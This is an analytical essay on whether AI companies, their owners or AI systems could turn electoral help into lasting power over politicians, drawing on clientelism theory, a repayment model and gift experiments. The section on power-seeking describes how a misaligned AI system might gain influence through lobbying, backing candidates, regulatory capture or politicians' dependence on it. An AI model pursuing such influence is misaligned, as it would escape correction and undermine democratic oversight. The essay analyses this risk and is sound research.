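# Could AI systems or their operators gain power through favours owed by politicians?

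## How help in an election could become power

Electoral help is anything that raises a candidate's chance of winning, such as money, staff, data, software, the persuasion of voters, or favourable distribution of the candidate's messages. AI companies can supply all of these. A politician who wins with such help may feel indebted, and whoever gave it may seek favours in return. The question is whether these favours could add up to lasting and growing power for AI companies and their owners, and possibly for AI systems acting on their own.

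In a hypothetical case, a candidate for governor of an American state wins by one percentage point. During the campaign, an AI company supplied the software that chose which voters her volunteers should call, lent her four engineers, and paid for advertisements through a separate committee. A year later, the legislature passes a bill that would make AI developers liable for harm their systems cause. The company asks her to veto it, and she does.

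She may have vetoed the bill out of gratitude, because she wants the engineers back for her next race, or because she fears the company will lend them to her opponent. Or she may have thought liability was a bad idea long before she heard of the company. In that case the company has no leverage over her, since leverage is the ability to get a politician to do something they would not otherwise have done. The public sees the veto but not her reason for it.

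### Patrons, clients and brokers

Political scientists call exchanges like this clientelism. A patron gives particular benefits to a client, who owes political support in return. The exchange is usually repeated and never written into a contract. A broker is a go-between who delivers votes to a politician. Hicken's review of the research, *Clientelism* (2011), found no agreed definition but four elements that many definitions share. First, the relationship is fundamentally between two people, even where a chain of brokers connects them. Second, each side gives on condition that the other does. Third, the patron ranks above the client. Fourth, both expect to deal with each other again, which separates clientelism from a single bribe to a policeman.

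In the textbook case of clientelism, a party gives a poor voter a job or a bag of rice in return for a vote. In the governor's case, the company is the patron and the politician is the client, who returns the favour through official acts. Trantidis's book *Clientelism*, which has the same title as Hicken's review, still calls the politician the patron even when the client is a large donor or a media owner, because the politician hands out the contracts and favourable laws. But it also observes that clients with that much to offer can be in the stronger bargaining position, even against ministers.

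The reversal changes what each side can check and punish. As Hicken points out, there is usually a delay between the vote and the reward, so each side needs a way to monitor the other and punish cheating. A party that buys votes cannot see how people vote, but a company that helped a governor win can read in the newspaper whether she delivered the veto it wanted. If she didn't, the company cannot take back her victory. If she had promised the veto first, she could not have forced the company to keep its engineers in her office until election day. Each side therefore faces a commitment problem, because once it has done its part, it cannot hold the other to its promise.

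Help in an election might become power through reciprocity, the returning of favours. Intrinsic reciprocity means repaying a kindness, or punishing an unkindness, despite being left worse off and expecting no future gain. Instrumental reciprocity means repaying because future benefits depend on it. It is uncertain how often either kind sustains a strict exchange, even between voters and parties. *The third wave of studies on clientelism in Latin America* reports Hicken and Nathan's judgement that clearly conditional and repeated trades are very rare in recent research.

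### Who would hold the debt

The operator of an AI system is the company or person that controls it, including its developer and the developer's owners. A politician may owe a favour to one of these and not the others. If the company lent engineers to a governor's campaign, she owes the company, which will still have a lobbyist in the state capital after its founders retire. If the owner paid for her advertisements out of a private fortune, she may feel that she owes the owner, who may want things unrelated to AI and who keeps her goodwill after selling the company.

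Campaigns can also buy AI services from consultants who rent a model from a developer. A governor who won with this help may not know whose model wrote her messages, and her gratitude goes to the consultant, whose role is roughly that of the broker in clientelism. The developer could still cut off the consultant's access before her next race, which would give it some leverage over her even though she owes it no favour for the last one.

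An AI system would be an unusual creditor, because either the politician would have to believe they could owe it a favour, or the system would have to collect through people, for instance by influencing what its operator asks for. It seems easier for a system to gain power through politicians' dependence on it. An office that can no longer draft a budget or run a campaign without a particular system has a reason to keep that system running, even if no one there feels grateful.

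### What the help can consist of

The simplest form of help is money, and American law mainly distinguishes between spending that a donor coordinates with a campaign and spending that the donor does independently. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. People in the AI industry now fund several. Federal law also capped what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates until June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the caps in *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al.* (2026). In a dissent quoted by Ballotpedia, Justice Elena Kagan objected that a donor can now give a party up to half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, but can give the candidate only $7,000 directly. The majority thought that disclosure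 and the rules against steering a party donation to a chosen candidate would prevent such abuse.

Software and staff are harder to price. In federal races, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) counts goods and services given free or below the usual charge as donations, known as in-kind contributions. The contribution is the difference between the normal price and what the campaign paid, so a $100,000 tool sold for $20,000 is an $80,000 contribution. Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates, so a company has to charge the full price. The rule works less well for early access to a model that nobody else can buy than for ordinary goods, because there is no going rate to compare.

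An operator could also persuade voters directly, through advertisements, tailored messages or chatbot conversations, or control what they see. Trantidis imagines a media owner who gives a presidential candidate weeks of favourable coverage shortly before a state auction, and whose company wins the contract once the candidate is in office. A firm that ranks posts on a social network, or whose assistant answers questions about the candidates, could do something similar, and no payment would have to appear in anyone's accounts.

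The cheapest form of help is a promise not to help the opponent.

Firms also gain influence outside elections, which makes the effect of any single favour hard to trace. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists lobbying, charitable giving, personal connections, public advocacy and the mobilisation of employees. A company that lent engineers to a governor has probably also hired a lobbyist and perhaps paid for a science museum, so an observer can't tell whether the engineers were the reason for the veto.

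### Four steps from a favour to lasting power

For electoral help to become power that grows, four things have to happen:

1. The help matters to the result, or the politician believes that it did.
2. The politician repays.
3. The debt outlasts a change of interest, so that she still repays when it has become costly to her.
4. The repayments increase the giver's capacity to help again.

The first step can happen if a politician believes that the help decided the election, even if it didn't. A governor who won by one point cannot know whether the calling software, a union's volunteers or rain in the other party's strongholds decided the race. Everyone who helped can claim to have made the difference, so the company has a claim but also many rivals. A governor who won by fifteen points has less reason to think that she owes any of them.

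Theory gives fairly exact conditions for when a politician will repay a favour, but holding office makes the debt less likely to last. Trantidis describes how a candidate who relies on one rich sponsor may, once elected, attract many others, until the original sponsor needs her favours more than she needs the sponsor's money.

The last condition determines whether the favours build on one another. If the veto saves the company a billion dollars and some of that money goes into the next election, or if the governor grants the company a contract that makes its software better at finding voters, then each returned favour helps the company do a larger one. Otherwise, the company has to start again at every election.

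The argument requires all four steps to hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the steps before it held. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. At 90 percent per step it is about 66 percent, and at 50 percent it is about 6 percent. A single unlikely step can greatly reduce the total. If three steps have a 90 percent chance and one has a 20 percent chance, the chance that all four hold is about 15 percent.

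In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied this kind of arithmetic to the much larger question of whether AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and got roughly 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent a year later. He warned about putting probabilities on loosely worded claims in a long argument, and the warning applies here too. Each probability should assume that the earlier steps held, which is easy to forget. For example, if one company owns the only campaign tool that works, its help matters more, the governor has more reason to return the favour, and the obligation probably lasts longer, so the later probabilities ought to rise together.

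The product also applies to a single politician, and an operator can help many. If each of the first three steps has a 70 percent chance, each politician has about a one in three chance of becoming a lasting debtor, so a company that helped thirty could expect about ten. Those ten might not remain debtors independently of each other, though, because one scandal could make it too politically damaging for any of them to be seen returning the favour.

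### Gratitude, dependence and fear

The governor might veto the bill because she is grateful for the company's help in the last election, because she will need its help in the next one, or because she fears what it might do for her opponent. People who write about political debts often fail to distinguish these motives, but different events affect each one.

| What changes | Gratitude | Dependence | Fear |
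| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company leaves politics for good | remains | ends | ends |
| A rival offers her the same help at the same price | remains | ends | remains |
| She cannot run for office again | remains | mostly ends | mostly ends |
| The company never helped her at all | absent | possible | possible |

The second row is replaceability, or how easily a politician can get the same help elsewhere. It matters a great deal for AI, because a tool that only one company has this year may be on general sale next year. Having other suppliers does little to reduce a politician's fear, though, since a governor with plenty of them can still lose to a well-funded opponent.

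An interest group can also gain influence with no past favour and very little money, by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) describes a group that gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to support its policy. Refusing would lose her the $2,000 and give her opponent $10,000, so in the model the small gift buys as much support as a $12,000 donation would without a threat. An earlier version, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), finds that in a close enough race both candidates may end up supporting the group while neither receives anything. If this is right, public donation records can badly understate a group's leverage, and may show nothing where threats work best.

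Gratitude leaves a record of the help, but American campaign finance law does little to restrict it. In its 2026 ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that limits on political spending may not target "general gratitude", influence or access. Congress may use such limits only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, the direct exchange of an official act for money. The limits therefore may not be designed to stop a governor from vetoing a bill out of gratitude when there was no deal.

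### Why influence over politicians counts as power

Researchers who study the risks of AI use the term power-seeking for gaining resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with almost any other goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. More resources and continued operation would help it do the job, so it could seek them without wanting power in any human sense. The overview treats people's use of AI to gain power for themselves separately, as misuse. The company in the governor's case would come under misuse, if it fits either category. An AI system that cultivated politicians for ends its designers never intended would be seeking power in the sense that worries Carlsmith.

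Politicians decide who may build data centres, who inspects AI systems and who may order one switched off, so an AI system or operator with a hold over them gains both resources and freedom from correction. Carlsmith's list of ways a misaligned system (one whose objectives have gone wrong) might gain influence includes lobbying, empowering candidates or parties, and regulatory capture, in which an industry steadily bends the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Some written scenarios of AI takeover use the same routes.

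An AI system would not necessarily pursue such influence just because it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he does not rob banks because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the case for catastrophe must also show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith had considered a similar objection and replied that people who would never devote their lives to getting rich will still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, whether an agent seeks power depends largely on how much it must give up to get it. Electoral help is often legal and sometimes takes few resources, so concern for others and the rule of law would deter an AI system from it less than from a coup. It also yields far less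 power than a coup, unless each returned favour helps the system gain more.

A politician who appears to repay a favour may have agreed with the backer all along. Helping politicians who already agree is called selection, and it is common. *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) cites numerous studies in which interest groups give to, and seek access to, policymakers who share their views. A close-election comparison compares candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost, because chance separates the two groups much as random assignment would. If the backers of narrow winners go on to receive more contracts than the backers of narrow losers, the victory probably caused the difference, but the comparison cannot show whether the winners were repaying a debt or acting on views they already shared with their backers.

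## When theory says a politician will repay

A governor who already agreed with an AI company would veto the liability bill whether or not she owed the company anything. Theories of exchange deal with the harder case, where the veto would hurt her in some way and she needs a reason to issue it anyway. Anthropologists and sociologists found several such reasons by studying gifts.

### The obligation to repay

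The anthropologist Marcel Mauss compared gift-giving among peoples of the Pacific, the American Northwest and elsewhere, and argued in *The Gift* (1925) that it was neither spontaneous nor disinterested. To accept a gift without giving back as much or more was "to become a client and subservient". At a potlatch, a feast of the American Northwest, a host might give away or destroy everything he had stored, and guests who could not match him lost rank. People also had a duty to accept gifts, because refusing one amounted to a declaration of war. Similarly, a candidate might accept engineers she does not need from an AI company because she worries that refusing them would seem hostile.

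The sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that every society has a norm of repayment. In *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish edition of his essay "The Norm of Reciprocity", Gouldner (1960) reduced it to two minimal demands: people should help those who have helped them, and they should not injure them. The second demand matters a great deal here because AI companies often just want politicians to leave them alone. A governor can meet it by declining to sponsor a bill or leaving an inspector's post vacant, and outsiders will see very little of this.

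In Gouldner's account, the size of the debt depends on how badly the recipient needed the help, how little the giver could spare, how unselfish the giver's motives seem and how freely the giver acted. By these standards, a rich AI company has a weak claim to repayment. A governor may owe more gratitude to a volunteer who gave up her weekends than to a company that gave a million dollars and plainly wanted something in return.

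Gouldner wrote that in the Philippines, a man whose compadre (someone tied to him through godparenthood) pays his doctor's bill has a duty to help the compadre's eldest son get a government job. He thought the same tendency existed in the United States, even in its bureaucracies, but was weaker and less legitimate there. But he also warned against assuming that people who receive benefits will always be grateful and repay them. When power is very unequal, the stronger side can take benefits without returning them. A candidate is weak when she seeks help but much stronger once she has won, which is when the company wants repayment.

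*Exchange and Power in Social Life* (Blau, 1964) distinguishes a purchase, which has stated terms, from a favour, which creates an unspecified obligation that the recipient decides how to meet. A homebuyer feels no gratitude to a bank that charges the normal interest, but may well feel some to a banker who lent without adequate collateral. By the same reasoning, a campaign that pays the full market price for software owes the company nothing more. Any personal debt comes from help the price didn't cover, such as early access to a model or an engineer who stayed until midnight.

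Two of Blau's observations suggest that a politician owes even less. People feel less obligation towards someone who benefited from helping them, as when a neighbour who enjoys chopping wood chops theirs. A governor may therefore feel less obligation to a company that used the campaign to test and advertise its product. In the Trobriand Islands of the western Pacific, commoners could give to a chief without gaining any standing over him, because both sides regarded the gifts as tribute. Blau concluded that giving makes the giver superior to a former equal, but not to someone whose superior position is already secure. A long-serving senator may also regard donations from a regulated industry as tribute.

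### Power as the other side's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that power belongs to a relationship, so a person or group should not be called powerful without saying over whom. It equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The governor depends on the company to the extent that she wants to win again and cannot find comparable help. The company also depends on her, because she signs or vetoes its bills, and whichever side depends less has the advantage.

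Emerson treated power as a potential that shows only when one party asks for something the other resists. If a company has never asked the governor for anything she disliked, both may be unsure whether it has a lot of leverage or none.

Blau made the idea of dependence more precise by arguing that it grows with the gap between what a supplier provides and what the next-best alternative would provide. If the company's software wins a campaign ten thousand votes and a rival's would win it nine thousand, the campaign depends on the company for only a thousand votes.

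Blau also showed how dependence can turn into fear. People come to see regular rewards as normal, so they experience losing them as punishment, as when someone is dismissed from a job they have held for years. Blau therefore counted withholding a regular reward as a form of coercive power. A governor who had run three campaigns on one company's system would probably feel attacked if the company simply stopped providing it.

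Blau reworked Emerson's scheme into a list of four ways a person can avoid submitting to someone who supplies a service they need. A person who cannot use any of them has to comply.

A politician can return a favour with something the supplier wants as much as she wants its help. The two then depend on each other, and Blau held that when two parties influence each other equally, neither has power over the other. A governor can do this more easily than most clients because she controls appointments, contracts and permits for data centres, and can offer whichever is easiest for her to give. The public may lose from such a trade, but the supplier cannot dictate the terms.

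She can also go elsewhere if rival developers, consultants or her own party offer something similar, though switching is rarely easy. Blau pointed out that people who commit themselves to one partner give up alternatives, and a campaign has made that commitment if its staff have learnt one system and its voter records are stored there. A supplier that wants to keep its power has to prevent her from switching, for instance by buying competitors or signing an exclusive deal with a party.

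Most clients cannot coerce their patrons. A poor voter, for example, cannot force a party boss to hand over a bag of rice. But a governor can threaten to cancel a company's contract or back a harsher bill. Courts and laws against retaliation limit what she can do, and a company she has bullied may help someone else next time. Blau wrote that weak actors can gain strength by forming coalitions, so legislators who all feared the same company might vote together to restrict its election spending. He thought that people whose power rests on resources protect it chiefly by supporting law and order and by resisting political control of exchange. If he was right, an AI company would have good reason to use its first favours to prevent limits on later ones.

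Finally, the politician can do without the help. This is easiest for a candidate with a safe seat, or one whose supporters dislike AI companies and would admire her for refusing. But Blau noticed that people's needs grow as others meet them. A campaign used to answering every voter's letter overnight may no longer be willing to take a week.

Using leverage can weaken it. In Blau's example, an employer who cuts the pay of workers who badly need their jobs makes other jobs relatively more attractive, and so loses some of his power over the workers. In the same way, a company that demanded an unpopular veto every year would make its help less attractive to the governor.

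The governor might change her views instead of switching suppliers. Emerson described this as "cost reduction", in which the weaker side adjusts its values until complying hurts less. After vetoing two liability bills under pressure, she might sincerely come to believe that such bills are bad. An observer could then mistake the company's leverage for selection.

### Why a promise is not enough

*The Political Economy of Clientelism* (Robinson and Verdier, 2002) tries to explain why politicians so often redistribute income through government jobs, which is a wasteful way to do it. Its explanation starts from the commitment problem. Nobody can write an enforceable contract for votes or laws, so an exchange of one for the other must be self-enforcing, meaning that each side gains by keeping to it.

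A job gives a voter a reason to stay loyal, because the politician can give it to one person, withdraw it, and make it depend on his own survival in office. A finished road doesn't, since the politician can't take it back or stop opponents from using it.

Help in a past election is like the road, because the company cannot take it back. Access to a model on the company's own servers is more like the job, because the company can grant it to a single politician and switch it off. If Robinson and Verdier are right, an AI company should get more lasting leverage from a service that campaigns rent than from the same value in cash.

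The favours the governor gives in return also vary in how easily she can withdraw them. Once she has issued a permit and the company has built its data centre, the company has less reason to keep her in office. A tax exemption that she has to renew every year would keep the company interested in her re-election. Each side does best by giving things it can withdraw and receiving things it can keep, so they may have trouble agreeing on a trade.

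### A condition for repayment

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Suppose that the company helps before every election and asks for one favour afterwards. The governor measures everything on a single scale, with these quantities:

- **b** is the value to her of the company's help in one election.
- **c** is the cost to her of the favour.
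- **r** is the value of the best help she could get from someone else.
- **t** is the damage the company can do her at the next election if she crosses it.
- **δp** is her patience, δ, multiplied by the chance that the relationship continues, p. Both lie between 0 and 1.

If she repays, she loses c now and receives b at the next election. If she refuses, she saves c now, but at the next election she receives r and suffers t. Refusing therefore costs her b − r + t at that election, which she discounts by δp. She repays if

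c ≤ δp(b − r + t).

The limit stays the same when the politician takes every later election into account. If V is the total value, from the moment of decision onwards, of repaying every time, then V = −c + δp(b + V), which gives V = (δpb − c)/(1 − δp). If she refuses, and is left with the other supplier and the damage at every later election, her total is δp(r − t)/(1 − δp). Requiring V to be at least that total gives the same inequality.

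Take b = 10 and δp = 0.6. The most the company can ask then depends on her alternatives and on the threat:

| Situation | r | t | Largest favour she will grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No other supplier and no threat | 0 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| A rival offers help worth 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| The same rival, and the company can do damage of 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 |
| A rival offers equally good help, and the company can do damage of 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

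A decent competitor removes four fifths of the company's leverage over the governor, and a moderate threat restores half of what was lost. The inequality does not include the help she has already received, so a governor who cared only about the future would ignore it, however much the company did to elect her.

For AI help, b would be how much the tool improves her chances of winning, through better targeting, persuasion or hours of staff work. It should be largest in close races. It may shrink as she gets more help, since Blau expected each additional unit of help to be worth less than the last. If both candidates need the best model to keep up with each other, its supplier may gain leverage over both even though neither gains an advantage over the other.

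The value of r depends on how far ahead the company is. A model that anyone can download raises r for every politician at once, while the cost of moving data and retraining staff lowers it.

The company could inflict the damage, t, by running advertisements for her opponent, lending the opponent the same engineers, or cutting off her software in October. An operator that also ran a social network could show her messages to fewer people. The threat is only as good as the company's willingness to carry it out, and doing so costs money and may bring bad publicity.

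The favour's cost to the politician, c, includes lost votes, angry allies and her own dislike of the policy. The company has some control over c, since it can ask for a changed definition on page 200 of a bill instead of a veto that makes the news. Even if it could only request favours with c up to 1.2, the company might still gain a lot from such changes.

The chance that the relationship continues, p, falls if the politician may lose, retire or reach a term limit, or if the company may go bankrupt or leave politics. If both sides know which election will be her last, they may never exchange favours at all. She has no reason to repay the company after that election, so it has no reason to help her in it. She then gains nothing by repaying after the previous election, so the company has no reason to help her in that one either, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about when the relationship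 will end prevents this. A political party may also prevent it, because the party outlasts its governors and can suffer for what they do.

### Threats that nobody carries out

If b and r are both 0, the governor will still grant a favour costing up to 2.4 when faced with a threat of 4. Chamon and Kaplan describe this kind of influence in their "iceberg" theory, in which most of the money that sways politicians is never spent.

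In one model, two candidates want to win, and an interest group wants a policy that voters dislike. Campaign spending sways voters to some extent. The group announces how much it will pay each candidate, depending on what both of them do. A candidate who refuses to support the policy can expect the group to give her opponent the legal maximum. If she gives in, the group doesn't have to make that payment, so it loses nothing by making the largest threat it can.

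In Chamon and Kaplan's worked example, where m is the legal maximum contribution, the group gives m to the likely winner of a lopsided race and receives support worth 2m, half of it for the money and half because of the threat. In a close race, the group gives nothing and receives support worth m from each candidate.

They used the American sugar industry to see whether such threats could be large enough to matter. Federal protection was worth more than $1 billion to the industry in 1998, while its political committees gave House candidates about $1.2 million. Eleven of those committees had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could give one candidate. If all eleven had threatened to give that sum to every House winner's opponent, the threats would have totalled $110,000 per seat and about $48 million across all 435 seats, forty times what the committees actually gave.

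However, the calculation counts the same reserves 435 times. A committee with $10,000 can punish one politician who refuses but not a hundred, so the threat works only while politicians do not refuse together. This would be less of a problem for a very rich AI company or owner, which could afford to punish many politicians at once.

The evidence from donations is indirect. Chamon and Kaplan found that in House elections from 1984 to 1990, committees that gave to both parties seldom gave to both candidates in the same race. Standard models predict an even split in very close races, but even where the winner took 51 percent or less of the two-party vote, only 7.4 percent of these committees' money went in matching amounts to both candidates. A group making threats would give to one side, but so would a group that preferred one candidate.

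Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document, and their closest case is tobacco. After Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against the industry, the share of its committees' donations going to Democrats fell from 49 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 1998, while total donations nearly quadrupled. The two largest tobacco companies kept giving mainly to safe winners, which would make little sense if they were only trying to elect Republicans.

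In the model, candidates can bind themselves to the group's policy before the election, but Robinson and Verdier say politicians cannot do this. If they cannot, the company has to aim its threat at the governor's next race, and that threat weakens as p falls. The model also has only one interest group, whereas in reality a parents' organisation or a union might make an opposing threat.

The best reason for a company to spend money punishing a politician who has already refused is to make other politicians believe its future threats. A company with business in fifty states has more to gain from that reputation than one that deals with a single governor.

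In the model, tighter limits on donations always reduce the group's influence, but they can increase the amount it visibly gives, because it can no longer rely as much on threats. Unlimited independent spending, which American courts have allowed since 2010, has the opposite effect, so a large group may get what it wants while spending less than before.

### What gratitude adds

For a governor in her final term with no further ambitions, δp is 0, so the inequality implies that she will refuse any favour that would leave her even slightly worse off. If she repays anyway, it is most likely because she agrees with the company or because of intrinsic reciprocity.

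We can add gratitude to the inequality as a term, g, for how bad she would feel about being ungrateful. She then repays if c ≤ δp(b − r + t) + g, where only g depends on what the company has already done for her. If g is 1, she will grant a favour with c up to 1 in her final term, and the governor with a rival supplier worth 8 will grant one with c up to 2.2 instead of 1.2.

Blau and Gouldner disagreed about how much the norm of reciprocity matters in getting people to return favours. Blau imagined someone who borrows a neighbour's tools and never does a favour in return. He loses the use of the tools, then the neighbour's trust, and then his reputation with everyone the neighbour talks to. He may also feel guilty, but Blau thought the norm only reinforced what self-interest had already started. Gouldner thought self-interest was not enough, because powerful people would be tempted to take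 benefits and give nothing back. He thought internalising the norm helped to restrain them.

A newly elected governor is a good example of the powerful person Gouldner had in mind. Laboratory experiments can partly answer whether people like her repay favours when they have nothing to gain. Real final terms are an imperfect test, because a governor in her last term may still want a seat on a company's board or hope that donors will support her party, and other donors are watching how she treats this one.

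It is also hard to say when the governor has repaid enough. Favours have no price, and Gouldner thought the norm might require only a roughly equal return, so she and the company can honestly disagree about whether one veto is enough. Gouldner expected societies to have ways of keeping people in debt, since people avoid breaking with those they owe. Blau noted that repaying too quickly is rude, because it suggests that one can't bear to owe the other person anything. Politicians have another reason to wait, because a veto in the week after a donation makes the donation look like a bribe.

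The governor has to weigh her gratitude against her duties to voters. Gouldner distinguished the duties people have because of their position from those they have because of what someone once did for them. A governor owes her constituents honest judgement because she is governor, and she owes the company something because it lent her four engineers. If she thinks the liability bill would protect many people, vetoing it may make her feel worse than ingratitude would. Gratitude is more likely to sway her when she cannot tell whether the public would gain or lose, as with a technical definition that only the company's lawyers have read closely.

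## Laboratory experiments on gifts and repayment

Laboratory experiments can isolate gratitude, which studies of governors' final terms cannot do. Participants are anonymous, change partners after each round and have nothing to gain by repaying. If they repay favours anyway, the most likely reason is intrinsic reciprocity, the term g in the inequality for repayment.

### A gift from a seller

In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) put students in a position much like the governor's. The students took a gift from an interested party and then made a choice that someone else paid for. The experiment involved 740 students in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary (*You owe me*, 2017).

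Each round had a client, two sellers, and a decision maker who bought one of the sellers' products on the client's behalf. The products were lotteries. For example, one might pay the client 5 or 11 tokens, and the other 3 or 17. The decision maker earned 20 tokens whatever she chose, and was told to act in the client's best interest. A seller earned 16 tokens if she chose his product and nothing if she didn't.

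Before anyone saw the products, one seller received a spare token. He could keep it or pass it to the decision maker, who would then receive two tokens. He never found out which product she chose, so she could not expect him to reward her for favouring him or punish her for ignoring him.

The 2012 version of *You Owe Me*, which reports on 356 students, shows how often decision makers chose the product of the seller who had the spare token:

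| That seller's product, compared with his rival's | No gifts possible | He gave the gift | He kept the token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth 2 tokens more on average | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Worth the same | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| Worth 2 tokens less | under 10% | 47% | rarely |
| Worth 6 tokens less | under 10% | 49% | rarely |
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |

The gift doubled the seller's chances. In the full results, Malmendier and Schmidt put its effect at 29 percentage points, slightly less than in the earlier version. The most striking result is in the fourth row, where almost half of the decision makers who had received two tokens bought the giver's product even though any sensible client would have preferred the rival's.

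This generosity had a limit. In a small set of extra rounds, the giver's product was worth 16 tokens less than his rival's. Decision makers then chose it about 36 percentage points less often than they had chosen an equally good product when there were no gifts, which implies that they chose it roughly one time in twenty. Gratitude might likewise fail to sway a governor on a law whose repeal she thought would be a disaster.

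The students were more careful with their own money. In a version with no client, the decision maker kept whatever her product paid. A gift then raised the giver's share of sales to only 55 percent, and fewer than 5 percent of decision makers bought the much worse product from a seller who had given them a gift. Politicians are usually in the same position as the students who had a client, since most of the cost of a favour to an AI company falls on other people. The c in the inequality includes only the part that falls on the governor.

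The decision makers estimated that their choices had matched their clients' wishes 64 percent of the time, which was almost exactly right. Nearly all of them believed that sellers gave the gift to influence them, and the sellers admitted it. These selfish motives did not stop people from repaying, although Gouldner had expected a debt to shrink when the giver's motives look selfish. Chao (2015) similarly found in another laboratory experiment that people returned favours simply because someone had intended to do them one, even if the giver had an ulterior motive and the favour was worth little. An AI company may therefore not need to hide why it is helping politicians for them to return the favour.

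The evidence that the students felt indebted is weaker. Of the 24 decision makers who played the basic version in the 2012 data, 15 agreed strongly that the gifts had influenced them. Ten of those 15 liked the giver better than the other seller and eight thought he deserved the sale, but only three felt obliged to buy from him. Fifteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but if gifts work mainly by making people like the giver, a governor may favour a company without thinking that she owes it a veto.

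Sellers who kept the token instead of giving it away lost sales. Even when they had the better product, their share of sales fell from 92 to 56 percent. If AI companies routinely lent engineers to campaigns, a company that stayed out of politics might lose goodwill as a result.

Some people react to gifts in the opposite way. In *When Money Can't Buy Political Love*, Burbidge, Cheeseman and Panin had participants in Ghana and Uganda play voters and candidates, and let some candidates offer a bribe before the vote. Voters were 14 percentage points more likely to support a candidate who could have offered a bribe but didn't. The results may differ because few students in Munich saw anything improper in a token, whereas many voters think buying votes is wrong. If so, an AI company would earn more gratitude with help that looks ordinary, such as software or staff training, than with help that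 looks like a payoff.

### Limits, disclosure and incentives

American campaign finance law relies heavily on limiting the size of gifts and publishing donors' names. Malmendier and Schmidt tested a version of each measure.

When the gift was three times as large, worth almost a third of the decision maker's wage, recipients were 22 percent less likely to favour the giver than with the smaller gift, according to the AEA. That is a drop of about 13 percentage points. In the 2012 version, 92 percent of sellers gave the large gift, so decision makers may have come to expect it and felt less grateful. A large gift also makes the giver's purpose more obvious, which may have led some people to resist.

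The drop is only weakly significant, so the safer conclusion is that tripling the gift did not increase favour. The large gift was still only six tokens. A sum that can decide an election also creates dependence and fear, which this experiment excluded, so the result does not show that a super PAC gets less for $10 million than for $10,000.

In the disclosure version, the client saw who could give a gift, whether he gave it and what the decision maker bought. This reduced the gift's effect by 7 percentage points, or by 8 when the client could also punish the decision maker. Both reductions could be due to chance. But where the giver's product was much worse, disclosure alone cut his sales by about 20 points, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Publicity may therefore discourage the most harmful favours while having little effect on ordinary ones. Klaus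 Schmidt, one of the two economists who ran the experiment, told the American Economic Association that gifts should be abolished in some domains.

Letting the client share his profits with the decision maker had a larger effect, but it could also backfire. In one version, he could offer her a tenth of them. In the 2012 data, when he did, she stopped buying much worse products from sellers who had given her gifts. When he chose not to, she bought the much worse product from the giver two thirds of the time, apparently to punish him for being stingy. Only about a quarter of clients made the offer.

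Voters cannot offer a governor a tenth of anything, but they can offer her another term.

### People who hold office

Politicians may be more or less grateful than students. In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark and colleagues (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. The politicians played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Those who had won returned favours more faithfully than those who had lost. Narrow winners and losers should be similar in other respects, so holding office probably caused the difference.

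This is some evidence against Gouldner's worry that powerful people will take benefits and give nothing back. One possible explanation is that politicians regularly trade votes and favours with people they will need again, and the habit carries over to a game with people they won't need again. In that case, their intrinsic reciprocity would have developed from instrumental reciprocity.

Behaviour in games like this seems to reflect how people behave outside them. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had citizens and political leaders in northern Mozambique play a game in which citizens could bribe leaders. Citizens sent bribes to the leaders whom the researchers had separately observed taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favour. A study of vote buying in Paraguay combines a laboratory game with real elections.

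None of these games shows whether leaders feel grateful for being put in office, which is the favour that matters most here. Drazen and Ozbay (2019), in *Does "being chosen to lead" induce non-selfish behavior*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Each group had two candidates and one citizen. A computer gave each person a preferred policy, a number from 0 to 100, and everyone earned more the closer the final policy was to their own number. In half of the sessions the citizen elected one of the candidates as leader, and in the rest the computer appointed one at random. The leader then chose the policy, and there was no second term.

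A purely selfish leader would choose her own number. Elected leaders chose a different number 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for appointed leaders. The cases were clearest when the leader's number lay between the voter's and the losing candidate's, because moving towards one meant moving away from the other. When elected leaders moved in these cases, they moved towards the voter more than three quarters of the time, while appointed leaders had no clear preference.

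Voting was free, and most voters chose the candidate whose number was closest to their own, but the leaders still rewarded them for their support. This makes it harder to separate selection from repayment, because a company that backs a candidate who already agrees with it may get slightly more agreement than she would have offered without its backing.

In a follow-up with several voters, Drazen and Ozbay found that leaders gave the most to a supporter whose vote had decided the election. This fits the first of the four steps from a favour to lasting power, which is that the politician must believe the help mattered.

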